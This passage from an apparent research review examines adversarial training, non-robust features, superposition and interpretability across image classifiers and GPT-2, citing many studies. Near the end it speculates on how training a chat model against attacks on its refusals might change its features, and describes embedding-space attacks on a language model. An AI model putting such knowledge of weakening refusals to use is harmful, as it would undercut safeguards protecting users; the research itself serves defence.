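The fixed rule gave lower accuracy than the random one but stronger evidence. If every dog is labelled "cat", everything a person would recognise as a dog predicts "cat" during training, so a network that relied on it would misclassify the test dogs. The new network still classified 43.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, where guessing gives 10%, so it must have learned a lot from the invisible changes. The fixed rule also deals with an objection to the random one. Gabriel Goh found that the altered images leak a little robust information about their new labels, but under the fixed rule the robust features point mostly to the wrong class.

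Non-robust features don't explain every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't exploit such features, and a new network trained on them could not learn to classify ordinary images. They also failed to fool other networks, which ordinary adversarial examples often fool. Ilyas and colleagues had predicted that difference, since two networks trained on similar data should learn similar non-robust features.

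In a companion experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until a robust network's last hidden layer responded to both in nearly the same way. They gave the resulting image the training image's label. A new network trained on these images without adversarial training was accurate on unaltered test images and resisted attacks fairly well. When they used a standard network to construct the images, the new network had almost no resistance. Some of the fragility therefore comes from features of the data that a robust network can filter out.

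Ilyas and colleagues concluded, as Casper later did, that models have to be made interpretable during training, because a method that only cleans up the explanation afterwards hides patterns the network uses. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect adversarial training to make features easier to understand.

However, adversarial training selects features by how far the attacker has to move the pixels, and human understanding enters only indirectly. Ilyas and colleagues worked this out for two classes of points scattered in bell-shaped clouds around their averages. A standard classifier weights each feature by its class average divided by its variance v. The robust classifier replaces v with a larger number:

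> robust variance = v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4)

Here λ gets smaller as the attacker gets stronger. Suppose the class averages are ±1 on one feature, with variance 1, and ±0.2 on another, with variance 0.01. Standard training gives these features weights of 1 and 20, so the classifier relies almost entirely on the second, where the class averages are close together but each class varies very little. With λ = 10, the variances become about 1.19 and 0.14, and the weights about 0.84 and 1.46. The angle between the gradient and the line joining the two averages shrinks from 76 to 49 degrees, so the gradient looks more like the visible difference between the classes. The gradient is easier for people to read only to the extent that the attacker's measure of distance resembles theirs.

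Non-robust features may also be less alien than the relabelling experiment suggests. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) proposed that many of them respond to small parts of familiar patterns, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than to unrelated quirks of the dataset. They trained networks on relabelled images, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, so that the networks would learn non-robust features. They then tested these networks on images rebuilt from a robust network's last hidden layer, so that only robust features should predict the class. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should have done no better than chance.

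On CIFAR-10, networks trained with random new labels classified 21–23% of the rebuilt images correctly, about twice the 10% expected from guessing. With the fixed rule, which should push accuracy below chance if robust and non-robust features are unrelated, they got 11–14%. On the nine-class ImageNet, where guessing gives 11%, they got 24–31% with random labels and 22–24% with the fixed rule. Springer and colleagues concluded that standard networks learn non-robust features that are entangled with robust ones. The ImageNet result supports this fairly well, but the fixed-rule result on CIFAR-10 is only just above chance. The test also assumes that the rebuilt images contain no useful non-robust features, which is only approximately true. If Springer and colleagues are right, better tools might help people make sense of many features in standard networks, and adversarial training would help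 less.

### Pictures from inside a robust network

The pictures that Casper cited came from *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, by Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019). The paper defines a network's representation of an image as the activations of the last hidden layer. Engstrom and colleagues changed a source image until a ResNet-50's representation of it matched that of a target image. With a standard network, the result usually still looked like the source, so two images that look completely different to a person could have almost the same representation.

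With a robust network, the result looked like the target. This held for different source images, for random noise, and even for targets from classes that were not in the training data. When Engstrom and colleagues limited how far the source image could change, its representation in the robust network came close to the target's only if the limit was far larger than the perturbation budget used in training, so the effect of training extended well beyond the small changes used in it.

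Engstrom and colleagues then used feature visualisation, which makes a picture of what a single unit responds to. It starts from noise or a photograph and repeatedly changes the pixels to increase the unit's activation. In a standard network, the result tends to be an abstract pattern or to look much like the starting image, so researchers usually add constraints that favour natural-looking pictures. These constraints can also suppress patterns that the unit does respond to. The robust network's units gave recognisable patterns without such constraints, and the patterns stayed the same across starting images. Engstrom and colleagues labelled one unit "insect legs" and another "long fish", and the test images that activated these units most contained the same things. They could also add a feature to a photograph by increasing the matching unit's activation.

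*Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks* (Harrington and Deza, 2022) describes an experiment with 12 people that helps show how much of an image a robust representation preserves. Harrington and Deza rebuilt photographs from the last hidden layers of a standard and a robust ResNet-50, then flashed images for a tenth of a second while participants looked at a central point. In one task, participants saw three images off to the side, one after another, and picked the odd one out. They could nearly always tell an original from a version rebuilt from the standard network, wherever it appeared. For the robust network, their accuracy fell towards chance as the images appeared further from the centre of vision.

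Images from a texture-based model of peripheral vision produced a similar decline. Harrington and Deza therefore suggest that a robust network keeps roughly the information that people take in from the corner of the eye. That is much closer to human vision than anything they found in the standard network, but people looking straight at the rebuilt images can still see that they differ from the originals. Participants also only had to tell whole images apart, which they could do without knowing what any feature represents.

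Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that robust networks depended more on shape and less on texture than standard networks. The robust networks held up better when an image's textures changed but its outlines remained, and did worse when images were cut into patches and shuffled, which destroys shape but keeps much of the texture. People also rely heavily on shape, so this is some evidence that robust networks' features are easier for them to understand.

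The evidence on backgrounds suggests the opposite. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds* (2022) compares how much accuracy networks lose when the object is corrupted with how much they lose when the background is corrupted. Adversarial training made ResNets significantly less sensitive to the object relative to the background, which suggests that they used the background more. People may find a robust network's features easy to recognise even if they would use different features to name the object.

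### Asking people to predict what a unit responds to

In 2020, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues called for extensive experiments with human subjects to confirm that robust vision models are closer to human perception. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran a large experiment of this kind in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, but they mainly asked whether bigger models and datasets make units easier to understand.

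The researchers tested 767 units from nine models, including a standard and a robust ResNet-50. The others ranged from GoogLeNet, an older network with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and included networks pre-trained on 400 million images. In most of the models, a unit was one channel of a convolutional network, which responds to the same pattern anywhere in the image. They picked the units at random, which prevented them from favoring those with the clearest pictures.

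In each trial, a participant saw two photographs in the middle of the screen, one that activated the unit strongly and one that activated it weakly. Nine strongly activating reference images appeared on one side and nine weakly activating ones on the other. The participant had to decide which photograph belonged with the strongly activating set. The choice would be easy if the images in that set all showed striped things and only one of the photographs did. Guessing gives a score of 0.5.

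The reference images were natural photographs from the ImageNet training set or synthetic images made by feature visualisation. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the visualisation method separately for each unit, because settings tuned for GoogLeNet did not work well on other models. They left the two vision transformers out of the synthetic condition because they knew of no visualisation method they trusted for those models. More than 1,900 people recruited online gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the checks for attention and care. About 30 people judged each unit in each condition.

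With synthetic images, people did substantially and significantly better on the robust ResNet-50 than on the standard one. They also did better on the robust network than on every other model except GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues had expected some benefit because a robust network has fewer adversarial patterns, which activate a unit without looking like anything recognisable. In a standard network, simple gradient ascent often produces these patterns, so visualisation methods suppress them by shifting and rotating the image while generating it.

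Natural photographs helped people more than synthetic images did for every model tested with both, including the robust one. With natural photographs, scores were around 0.8 for all nine models, and most of the differences between models were not statistically significant. The paper shows the two ResNets' scores in a bar chart, but anyone can calculate the exact scores from the raw responses in the public dataset *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023).

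Participants also rated their confidence. Confident answers were more often right than unconfident ones for almost all the models when participants saw natural photographs, but for two models at most when they saw synthetic images. People therefore had little sense of when they had misread a synthetic image, which is a problem for anyone who judges a visualisation by how clear it looks.

The score of 0.8 came from an easier version of the task, in which the photographs in the middle were among the most extreme in the dataset for that unit. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with less extreme photographs and the same reference images. Even with photographs from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, scores with natural references dropped sharply, and scores with synthetic references fell close to chance. Scores with natural references dropped again at the 95th percentile.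 Units that were easy in the first version did not necessarily stay easy in the harder ones.

The harder task would be unfair if a unit responded to one thing at its highest activations and to something else at lower ones. Zimmermann and colleagues checked the activations of 15 GoogLeNet units and found a single smooth peak with no separate cluster at the top, which makes this less likely. They ran the harder versions only on the standard ResNet-50 and on a ResNet-50 trained with CLIP, a method that learns from images and their captions, so we can't tell from their results whether the robust network's advantage with synthetic images would hold on a slightly harder task.

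### Better pictures of much the same units

When the reference images are synthetic, a participant's score depends both on whether the unit responds to something coherent and on whether the visualisation method can depict it. Natural photographs don't depend on the visualisation method, so the score depends much more on the unit. Adversarial training clearly improved scores with synthetic references, but the models differed little with natural ones. The simplest explanation is that adversarial training improved the synthetic images much more than it improved people's understanding of the units.

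The size of the study limits what can be concluded from this. Zimmermann and colleagues chose enough units to reliably detect a difference of about 10 percentage points between models, which they considered the smallest that would matter in practice. They could easily have missed an advantage of three or four points with natural photographs.

Second, people can do well with natural photographs without knowing what the unit detects. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Its most activating photographs would nearly all show birds, so a participant could match bird to bird without learning whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks or sky. Synthetic images are meant to isolate the feather, and if a robust network's visualisations do this better, people may learn something from them that this task doesn't measure. A better test would be to ask people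 to predict how the unit's activation changes when researchers remove the feathers from a photograph.

Visualisations can also be wrong. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos and colleagues built circuits that make feature visualisations show arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the network behaves on natural images. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a circuit, but because one can be built, a clear, stable picture is not enough to establish what a unit does.

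An automated version of the human test has since made much larger comparisons possible. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with DreamSim, a measure of image similarity tuned to human judgements. Their program compares each of the two photographs with the reference images and calculates the probability of a correct choice. For units that people had already judged, its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.80, close to the maximum that noise in the human data allows. They also selected units that the program scored as especially easy or hard, and 236 new participants found them easy or hard as predicted.

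They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models, using natural photographs as references. The model averages ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. The robust ResNet-50 ranked below the standard one. This is only one pair of networks within a narrow range of scores, but it gives no sign that robust models have an advantage the human study was too small to detect.

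This result is also slightly surprising, because more accurate models tended to have lower scores (a correlation of about −0.5) and adversarial training usually lowers accuracy. That pattern alone would suggest that the robust network should score higher. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel saw the same trade-off while training one ResNet-50. Its score jumped to about 0.93 in the first pass through the data, then declined as accuracy rose. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognise.

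The human and automated comparisons both score units one at a time, so they would miss a feature that the network spreads over many units. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel tried sparse autoencoders on two layers. In a GoogLeNet layer whose units already averaged 0.91, the autoencoders' features scored about the same as the original units. In a ResNet-50 layer whose units averaged 0.854, they scored up to 0.922. That gain is more than half the gap between the best and worst of the 835 models, and it came from defining features differently, without retraining the network.

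## How adversarial training changes the number and overlap of features

One reason a network might spread a feature over several units is superposition. A layer with 512 units can have at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, so if it represents more features than that, some of their directions have to overlap. When one feature is active, the features that overlap with it appear slightly more or less active than they really are, which is called interference. If attackers exploit interference, adversarial training should push a network towards less overlap and make its features easier to tell apart. This happens in small artificial networks, but in image classifiers it seems to depend on the task and the size of the network.

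### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer with two units has to represent three features. It can give each feature an arrow of length 1, with the arrows 120 degrees apart:

> A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activations are the sum of the active features' arrows, each multiplied by the feature's strength. To read a feature, the network multiplies each activation by the matching coordinate of the feature's arrow and adds the results. When A alone is active with strength 1, the activations are (1, 0), so the network reads 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. The false readings for B and C are interference. A ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, corrects them. When A and B are both active with strength 1, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the network reads 0.5 for each, half the true strength. When all three are active with strength 1, the arrows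 cancel out and every reading is zero. The arrangement therefore works only if the features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active at the same time.

More generally, for arrows of length 1:

> reading of j = strength of j + the sum, over every other feature i, of (strength of i × overlap of i and j)

The overlap is 1 for two arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite arrows. A ReLU alone doesn't remove interference from positive overlaps, but the network can learn to subtract a small constant from each reading, so that weak false readings fall below zero and the ReLU sets them to zero. This is usually enough on ordinary inputs, because few features are active and each reading has few sources of interference, but an attacker can add many more.

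Suppose 100 features share 20 dimensions as evenly as possible, so that a typical pair has an overlap of about 0.2, positive or negative. Suppose also that an attacker can change the input by a total distance of 0.1. Without overlap, the best attack on one feature changes only that feature and shifts its reading by 0.1. With overlap, the best attack changes the target feature by only 0.045 and each of the other 99 features by about 0.009. Each of those smaller changes shifts the target's reading by about 0.0018, and together they shift it by about 0.18. The total shift is 0.22, more than twice the shift possible without overlap.

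### Overlap and vulnerability in toy models

Most experiments on this question use a small network from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. It squeezes a list of features into fewer dimensions and then tries to rebuild the list:

> h = Wx
>
> x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x holds the n feature values, h has only m dimensions, each column of W is one feature's arrow, and b holds the constants that the network adds to the readings. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′. Because the researchers generate the features themselves, they know exactly what the network should represent, and they control the sparsity S, the probability that a feature is zero. A column of W has a length close to 1 if the network represents that feature and close to 0 if it doesn't. Adding up the squares of all the entries of W therefore gives roughly the number of features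 represented:

> features per dimension = ‖W‖² / m

A value above 1 means superposition. During training, the benefit of representing another feature competes with the interference it causes. Representing more than m features is worth the interference only if the model has a ReLU and the features are sparse enough. In a model with five features and two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that the network represented only two features when all were always active. At 80% sparsity it represented four, as two pairs of opposite arrows (antipodal pairs), and at 90% it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon.

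Elhage and colleagues then attacked models of varying sparsity with a budget of 10% of the average input's length. As superposition formed, the models became more than three times as vulnerable, and vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. Ordinary gradient attacks worked poorly on very sparse inputs, where most ReLUs output zero and give no gradient, so they calculated the best attack on each feature directly from the overlaps. They also briefly tried adversarial training, which reduced superposition, but removing superposition completely required training with attacks as large as 80% of the input's length. They were reluctant to guess how much of the vulnerability of real networks comes from superposition.

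Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs the models are tested on, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of overlap. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, avoided this problem by comparing models trained differently at the same sparsity. They trained pairs of models with 100 features and 20 dimensions at 30 levels of sparsity. One model in each pair had standard training, and the other, the robust model, trained on an equal mix of unaltered and attacked inputs, again with a budget of 10%. At a given sparsity, the robust model represented fewer features per dimension. In a pair they examined closely, the average interference between different features was about twice as high in the standard model as in the robust one.

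The number of features per dimension doesn't fully determine vulnerability, though. Robust models were often harder to attack than their level of superposition would suggest, and vulnerability fell when the features formed antipodal pairs. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some patterns of overlap are safer than others, but they haven't worked out which ones. Robust and standard models trained at the same sparsity arranged their features in very similar patterns, so in these models adversarial training seems to reduce the number of features more than it rearranges them.

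### A test on a real image network

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Gorton and Lewis needed an indirect measure. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ResNet-18 image classifiers, which other researchers had trained on ImageNet with four perturbation budgets, including zero. Each autoencoder could use only 8, 16 or 32 features per input. At each limit, the more robust the network, the more accurately the autoencoder reconstructed its activations.

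They read this as a sign of less superposition. When a network represents more features, the autoencoder has more to learn and more features are active on each input. Heavy overlap between features also makes the autoencoder more likely to mistake one for another. They had first rescaled each network's activations to the same average and spread, so a difference in scale can't explain the result, and they could think of no cause other than reduced superposition.

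Another possible explanation is that a robust network's activations vary mainly along a few directions, which would let an autoencoder rebuild them well with few features, however much the features overlap. Robust networks usually lose some accuracy on unaltered images, so they may well carry less information about each image. They could therefore represent fewer features, but that wouldn't show that the remaining features overlap less. The paper also reports layer widths of up to 2,048, which match the larger ResNet-50. A ResNet-18 ends with a width of 512, so the paper probably misreports either the network or the widths.

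Gorton and Lewis also counted how many autoencoder features were active on unaltered and attacked images. In the last group of layers, the average rose from 126 to 351 under a PGD attack, as one would expect if attackers activate many features to disturb a few. This result is similarly ambiguous, because an autoencoder may need more features to reconstruct any activations unlike those it was trained on, whether or not they involve interference.

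### When there is no overlap to exploit

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2026) studies the link between feature overlap and attacks in classifiers. It uses an artificial task in which each input contains pieces of evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. The researchers can therefore recalculate the correct class after an attack and count only real mistakes. With image data, they would have to assume that the attack left the true class unchanged.

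The network had to pass the evidence through a narrow layer before choosing a class. When this layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network represented the classes at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any perturbation size tested. Any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the right answer. When the layer was narrower, attacks succeeded, and Stevinson and colleagues could predict them from the overlaps. The cosine similarity between the attacks PGD found and the predicted ones was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and a random direction gives about 0.

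Two further tests make it less likely that the small size of the narrow layer was the cause. When Stevinson and colleagues added classes but kept the layer the same size, accuracy under attack fell steadily as the overlap grew. When they forced one class to stay at right angles to the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not change the evidence for that class.

Superposition is therefore enough to make a network vulnerable, but these experiments don't show that it is necessary. The network had two linear layers and little else for an attacker to exploit. Stevinson and colleagues make the same point, and their tests on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, support it. They put a narrow layer just before the final class scores, then checked whether the overlaps between class directions predicted how much each attack pushed the image towards each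 class. They left out each attack's starting and target classes, since any successful attack changes the scores for both.

On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer but 0.16 with ten dimensions, one for each class. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. These figures come from successful attacks, so the wider networks were still vulnerable. The cause may be overlap in earlier layers, which this comparison doesn't measure, or something other than superposition.

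Another of their results bears on Casper's suggestion that adversarial training is one regulariser among several. As they increased the strength of weight decay, a common regulariser that keeps weights small, the number of dimensions that a transformer effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the attacks and the overlaps rose from 0.14 to 0.79. This constraint appears to have increased overlap, so if adversarial training reduces overlap, it doesn't do so merely by constraining the weights. Stevinson and colleagues left the effect of adversarial training on overlap for later work.

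### Which features robust training drops

Gorton and Lewis showed that adversarial training reduces superposition in toy models, but not how. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that the network stops representing non-robust features, as defined by Ilyas and colleagues, and so has fewer features to fit into the same space.

To test this, Elimadi used the same toy model, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, but multiplied the values of 30 robust features by 6.0 and those of 70 fragile features by 0.2. Elimadi trained a robust and a standard model at each of four sparsity levels and counted a feature as dropped if its arrow was shorter than 0.01. At all four levels, the robust model dropped all 70 fragile features and no others. The standard model dropped no features at the two highest sparsity levels.

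The match is less impressive given how large the attack is relative to the fragile features. In Elimadi's published code, an active feature at a sparsity of 0.9 has a value between 0.9 and 1 before scaling. After scaling, an active robust feature is between 5.4 and 6, and an active fragile one is between 0.18 and 0.2. On average, three robust and seven fragile features are active, so a typical input is about 9 units long. The attack's budget is 10% of the average length, or about 0.9. Seven active fragile features have a combined length of about 0.5, so the attacker could erase all of them without using the whole budget.

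A network trained against such an attack gains little by keeping the fragile features. Dropping one adds at most 0.2² = 0.04 to the squared error, while keeping it lets the attacker use the whole budget on it and add about 0.9², or 0.8. The same attack on a robust feature adds about as much error, but dropping that feature could add up to 36. The 30/70 split therefore largely follows from the thirtyfold difference in size between robust and fragile features.

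The experiment shows that adversarial training, not the sparsity of the data, causes the network to drop the fragile features, because the standard models at the two highest sparsities kept them. It doesn't test whether real non-robust features are weak in the same way, or whether a network would drop them if the difference were smaller. A harder test would spread the sizes evenly between 0.2 and 6 and check whether the cut-off moves with the attack's budget.

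Elimadi also trained models on data in which all 100 features had the same distribution, so every feature was equally large and equally common. The robust models still dropped more features than the standard ones. Elimadi attributes this to distinct classes of feature, but this data contained none. A simpler reading is that representing many features at once hurts performance more under attack, so the network drops some even when none is more fragile than the rest. The four sparsity levels also come from the range in which the effect appears. Below a sparsity of about 0.7 both kinds of model dropped most features, and above about 0.98 both kept them all.

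A second part of Elimadi's explanation, that the dropped features interfered more with others, is harder to assess. The overlaps between features are the entries of WᵀW, a 100-by-100 table. The paper's formula instead uses WWᵀ, a 20-by-20 table that compares hidden units, so its rows can't be sorted into kept and dropped features. The surrounding text describes overlaps between features, so the error may be only in the formula. But Elimadi also rescaled the arrows before measuring the overlaps, which would be a problem even with the right table. An arrow shorter than 0.01 has almost no effect on the network, and stretching it to full length gives a large interference score to a feature that hardly interferes with anything.

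Stevinson and colleagues instead argue that the same feature can be robust if the network represents it at right angles to the directions that determine the answer, and fragile if it overlaps with them. If they are right, a network could become more robust by changing a feature's direction without removing the feature. This would help little in Elimadi's data, because the fragile features there are too small to survive the attack in any direction.

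### When feature counts go up

In all of these toy models, the network is trained to reconstruct a fixed set of features in the data, usually more than it has room to represent. It can drop features under attack, but it can't learn new ones as a defence. A classifier can, since it may compute any feature that helps it predict the right label.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can raise or lower the number of features in image classifiers. To count them, they train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and work out each feature's share of the total activation over many inputs. They then convert the shares into an effective number of features:

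> pᵢ = total activation of feature i / total activation of all features
>
> F = exp( −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …) )

The expression inside the brackets, including its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares, which is highest when all features are equally active. Four features with shares of 25% each give F = 4. If one feature has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6, because the weaker three count for less. Bereska and colleagues divide F by the number of units in the layer and treat a result above 1 as superposition. In toy models where they could check the measure, it correlated at 0.94 with a reference value they calculated from the model's weights.

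The experiments trained networks with PGD at several attack budgets on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and varied the number of classes and the network size. They measured features on both unaltered and attacked images.

| Network or task | Effect of adversarial training on the effective number of features |
|---|---|
| Two classes | Rises, at most to double |
| Three classes | Rises with a small budget, then falls as the budget grows |
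| Ten classes | Falls by up to 60%, especially in early layers |
| One hidden layer, 8 units | Falls, whatever the number of classes |
| One hidden layer, 512 units | Rises, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | Falls by up to 50% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, deep layers | Rises up to fourfold |
| The same ResNet at a quarter of the width | Early fall is weaker, and the deep rise disappears |

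Bereska and colleagues attribute the pattern to how demanding the task is relative to the network's capacity. They explain that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while one with too little prunes features. The overall trends are statistically strong, but fully connected networks sometimes had fewer features on two-class tasks than on three-class ones, contrary to the trend. Results for these networks were also weaker than those for convolutional networks (p-values of about 0.09, against less than 0.02). The trend for ResNet-18 is based on only four widths.

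These results seem to contradict those of Gorton and Lewis, who found signs of fewer features in robust ResNet-18s. The difference may be due to the task, since Gorton and Lewis used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, while Bereska and colleagues used CIFAR-10, which has ten. A network of the same design has much less spare capacity on ImageNet, so under Bereska and colleagues' explanation, adversarial training should reduce the number of features there.

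The two measures can also give conflicting results for the same network. If a layer has 1,000 features, each active equally often but only one active on any image, its effective number of features is 1,000, yet an autoencoder limited to eight features per image can reconstruct the activations almost perfectly. If a layer has only 20 features, all active on every image at varying strengths, its effective number is about 20, but the same autoencoder will probably reconstruct the activations poorly. Reconstruction error depends mostly on how many features a single image needs, while the effective number, which is based on entropy, depends mostly on how evenly the network uses its features across the whole dataset. If adversarial training made a network use more features overall but fewer per image, its effective number would rise while its reconstruction error fell.

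A higher count doesn't necessarily mean more overlap. If a layer of 512 units goes from 100 effective features to 200, all 200 could still be at right angles to each other. The count also depends on the quality of the autoencoder, and can change with its settings and random starting point, so Bereska and colleagues recommend using the count only to compare networks under the same settings. Their results are fairly good evidence that adversarial training doesn't always simplify a network, but weaker evidence that it sometimes increases interference.

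Features take time to inspect even when they don't overlap. Bereska and colleagues note that if robust networks were easier to understand just because they had fewer features, counts should always fall. They suggest two alternatives: robust networks may replace obscure features with a larger number of more recognisable ones, or robustness may make a network easier to understand only where the network is short of space. Their feature counts can't show which is right, because they don't measure what the features mean.

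### Are neurons tangled in the first place?

Adversarial training can untangle a network's features only if they are tangled to begin with. Several papers from 2026 argue that individual neurons, meaning single units in the middle of an MLP, are easier to interpret than most researchers had thought, at least in language models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that circuits built from neurons can be as sparse as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features.

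*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, reports preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B. He estimates that about 90% of its neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He says the figures depend on what counts as a single job and on how far one looks into weak activations.

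Cammarata also reinterprets a circuit he helped discover in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Researchers took this as a classic example of superposition. They thought the network stored the car feature there for later layers to recover. He now points out that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the name "John". Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

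Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised MLPs of a 35-billion-parameter model raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The paper still found some neurons with several unrelated functions. Co-author Owen Lewis had argued a year earlier that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples.

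In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed per word fragment rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. That is too many for anyone to inspect by hand, even if each neuron has one clear function.

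These findings weaken the case that superposition makes neurons unreadable, but they don't show that features never overlap. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a neuron can respond to several unrelated things without superposition, for example when the features are at right angles to one another but don't line up with the neurons. Conversely, neurons that each respond to only one thing can still write to overlapping directions if the residual stream has fewer dimensions than there are neurons. Stevinson and colleagues give the example of Llama 3 8B, which scores more than 128,000 word fragments from a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. At most 4,096 of the directions it uses for those scores can be at right angles to one another, so some of them must overlap.

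The refusal direction also lies in the residual stream, so it could be subject to interference even if individual neurons were easy to interpret. None of these studies compared a robust language model with a standard one. But if most neurons were already easy to interpret, adversarial training would have less room to improve them, and any benefit would have to come from how features combine in the residual stream or in circuits.

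### A prediction for refusal

Nobody has yet applied Bereska and colleagues' feature count to refusals in a chat model, so what follows is an extrapolation from image classifiers. In those classifiers, adversarial training increased the number of features when the tasks had two classes and the networks were wide. Refusing is close to a two-way decision, since the model either helps or declines, and it happens inside a very large network. Training a chat model against attacks on its refusals might therefore add new ways of triggering a refusal without removing many old ones.

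There are good reasons to doubt this prediction. A chat model has to recognise many kinds of harmful request before it makes the two-way choice, and the same network has to do everything else the model is used for, so it may have little spare capacity. In Elimadi's separate experiment with GPT-2, a small language model, the robust version used fewer features on its task, although that task was not refusal. To test the prediction directly, researchers could train sparse autoencoders with identical settings on a standard and a robust chat model, then compare how many features are active on harmful requests and how many of those they must remove before each model stops refusing.

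## Sparse features and circuits in an adversarially trained language model

Nobody seems to have run that test on refusals, but in September 2026 Elimadi published a similar test on a much simpler behaviour, comparing standard and robust versions of GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter language model.

### Two versions of one model

Elimadi first tried to train the models from scratch. After 9.9 billion word fragments, the standard one solved the task only 55.4% of the time, which left little behaviour to study. The original GPT-2 Small solves it 99.7% of the time, so Elimadi started from that model instead and trained seven copies on another billion fragments of web text, all in the same order. One copy had ordinary training. The other six had embedding-space adversarial training, with a loss that mixed ordinary and attacked text:

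> loss = (1 − α) · loss on ordinary text + α · loss under attack

The attack took ten PGD steps and could move each fragment's vector by up to 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the average vector length. The weight α was 0.2 or 0.5.

The task, indirect object identification, comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A simple method is to find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues traced roughly this method to 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small. The score is the model's logit for "Mary" minus its logit for "John", where a logit is the raw number that the model turns into a probability. All seven of Elimadi's models preferred the right name in at least 99.4% of sentences, but they may still have differed in how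 strongly they preferred it, which accuracy doesn't measure.

As in Mądry and colleagues' image networks, training against a one-step attack gave false robustness. In one of Elimadi's early attempts, a model trained this way had a loss of 1.20 under the one-step attack and 24.70 under a ten-step attack. Elimadi therefore rejected any robust model whose losses under the two attacks differed by more than 0.10. Four of the six passed, and the main comparison uses the most robust of them, with a budget of 10% and α = 0.5. The ten-step attack raised that model's loss by 0.36 and the standard model's by 1.64. This means the attack typically made the correct next fragment about 1.4 times less likely in the robust model and about 5 times less likely in the standard one. These tests used only gradient attacks on the word vectors, so they don't show that the model resists an attacker who rewrites the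 text.

### Fewer active features

Elimadi trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream about two-thirds of the way through each model. Each autoencoder had 12,288 features and used 32 of them per word fragment on average. The reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for the robust model, and three training runs per model gave almost the same figures. When Elimadi rescaled all the activation vectors to the same length, the gap grew to about 12%, so the robust model's advantage doesn't come from smaller activations.

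On the name task, 1,196 features were active in the robust model, compared with 1,612 in the standard one. These counts include every feature that was active at one of the three names or the final word in at least one sentence, so many of the features probably represent particular names and play no part in choosing between them. Elimadi also used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the score. It took 276 features in the robust model and 343 in the standard one to account for 90% of the total contribution, but only 43 and 48, respectively, to account for half. Most of the difference was therefore among features that contributed little.

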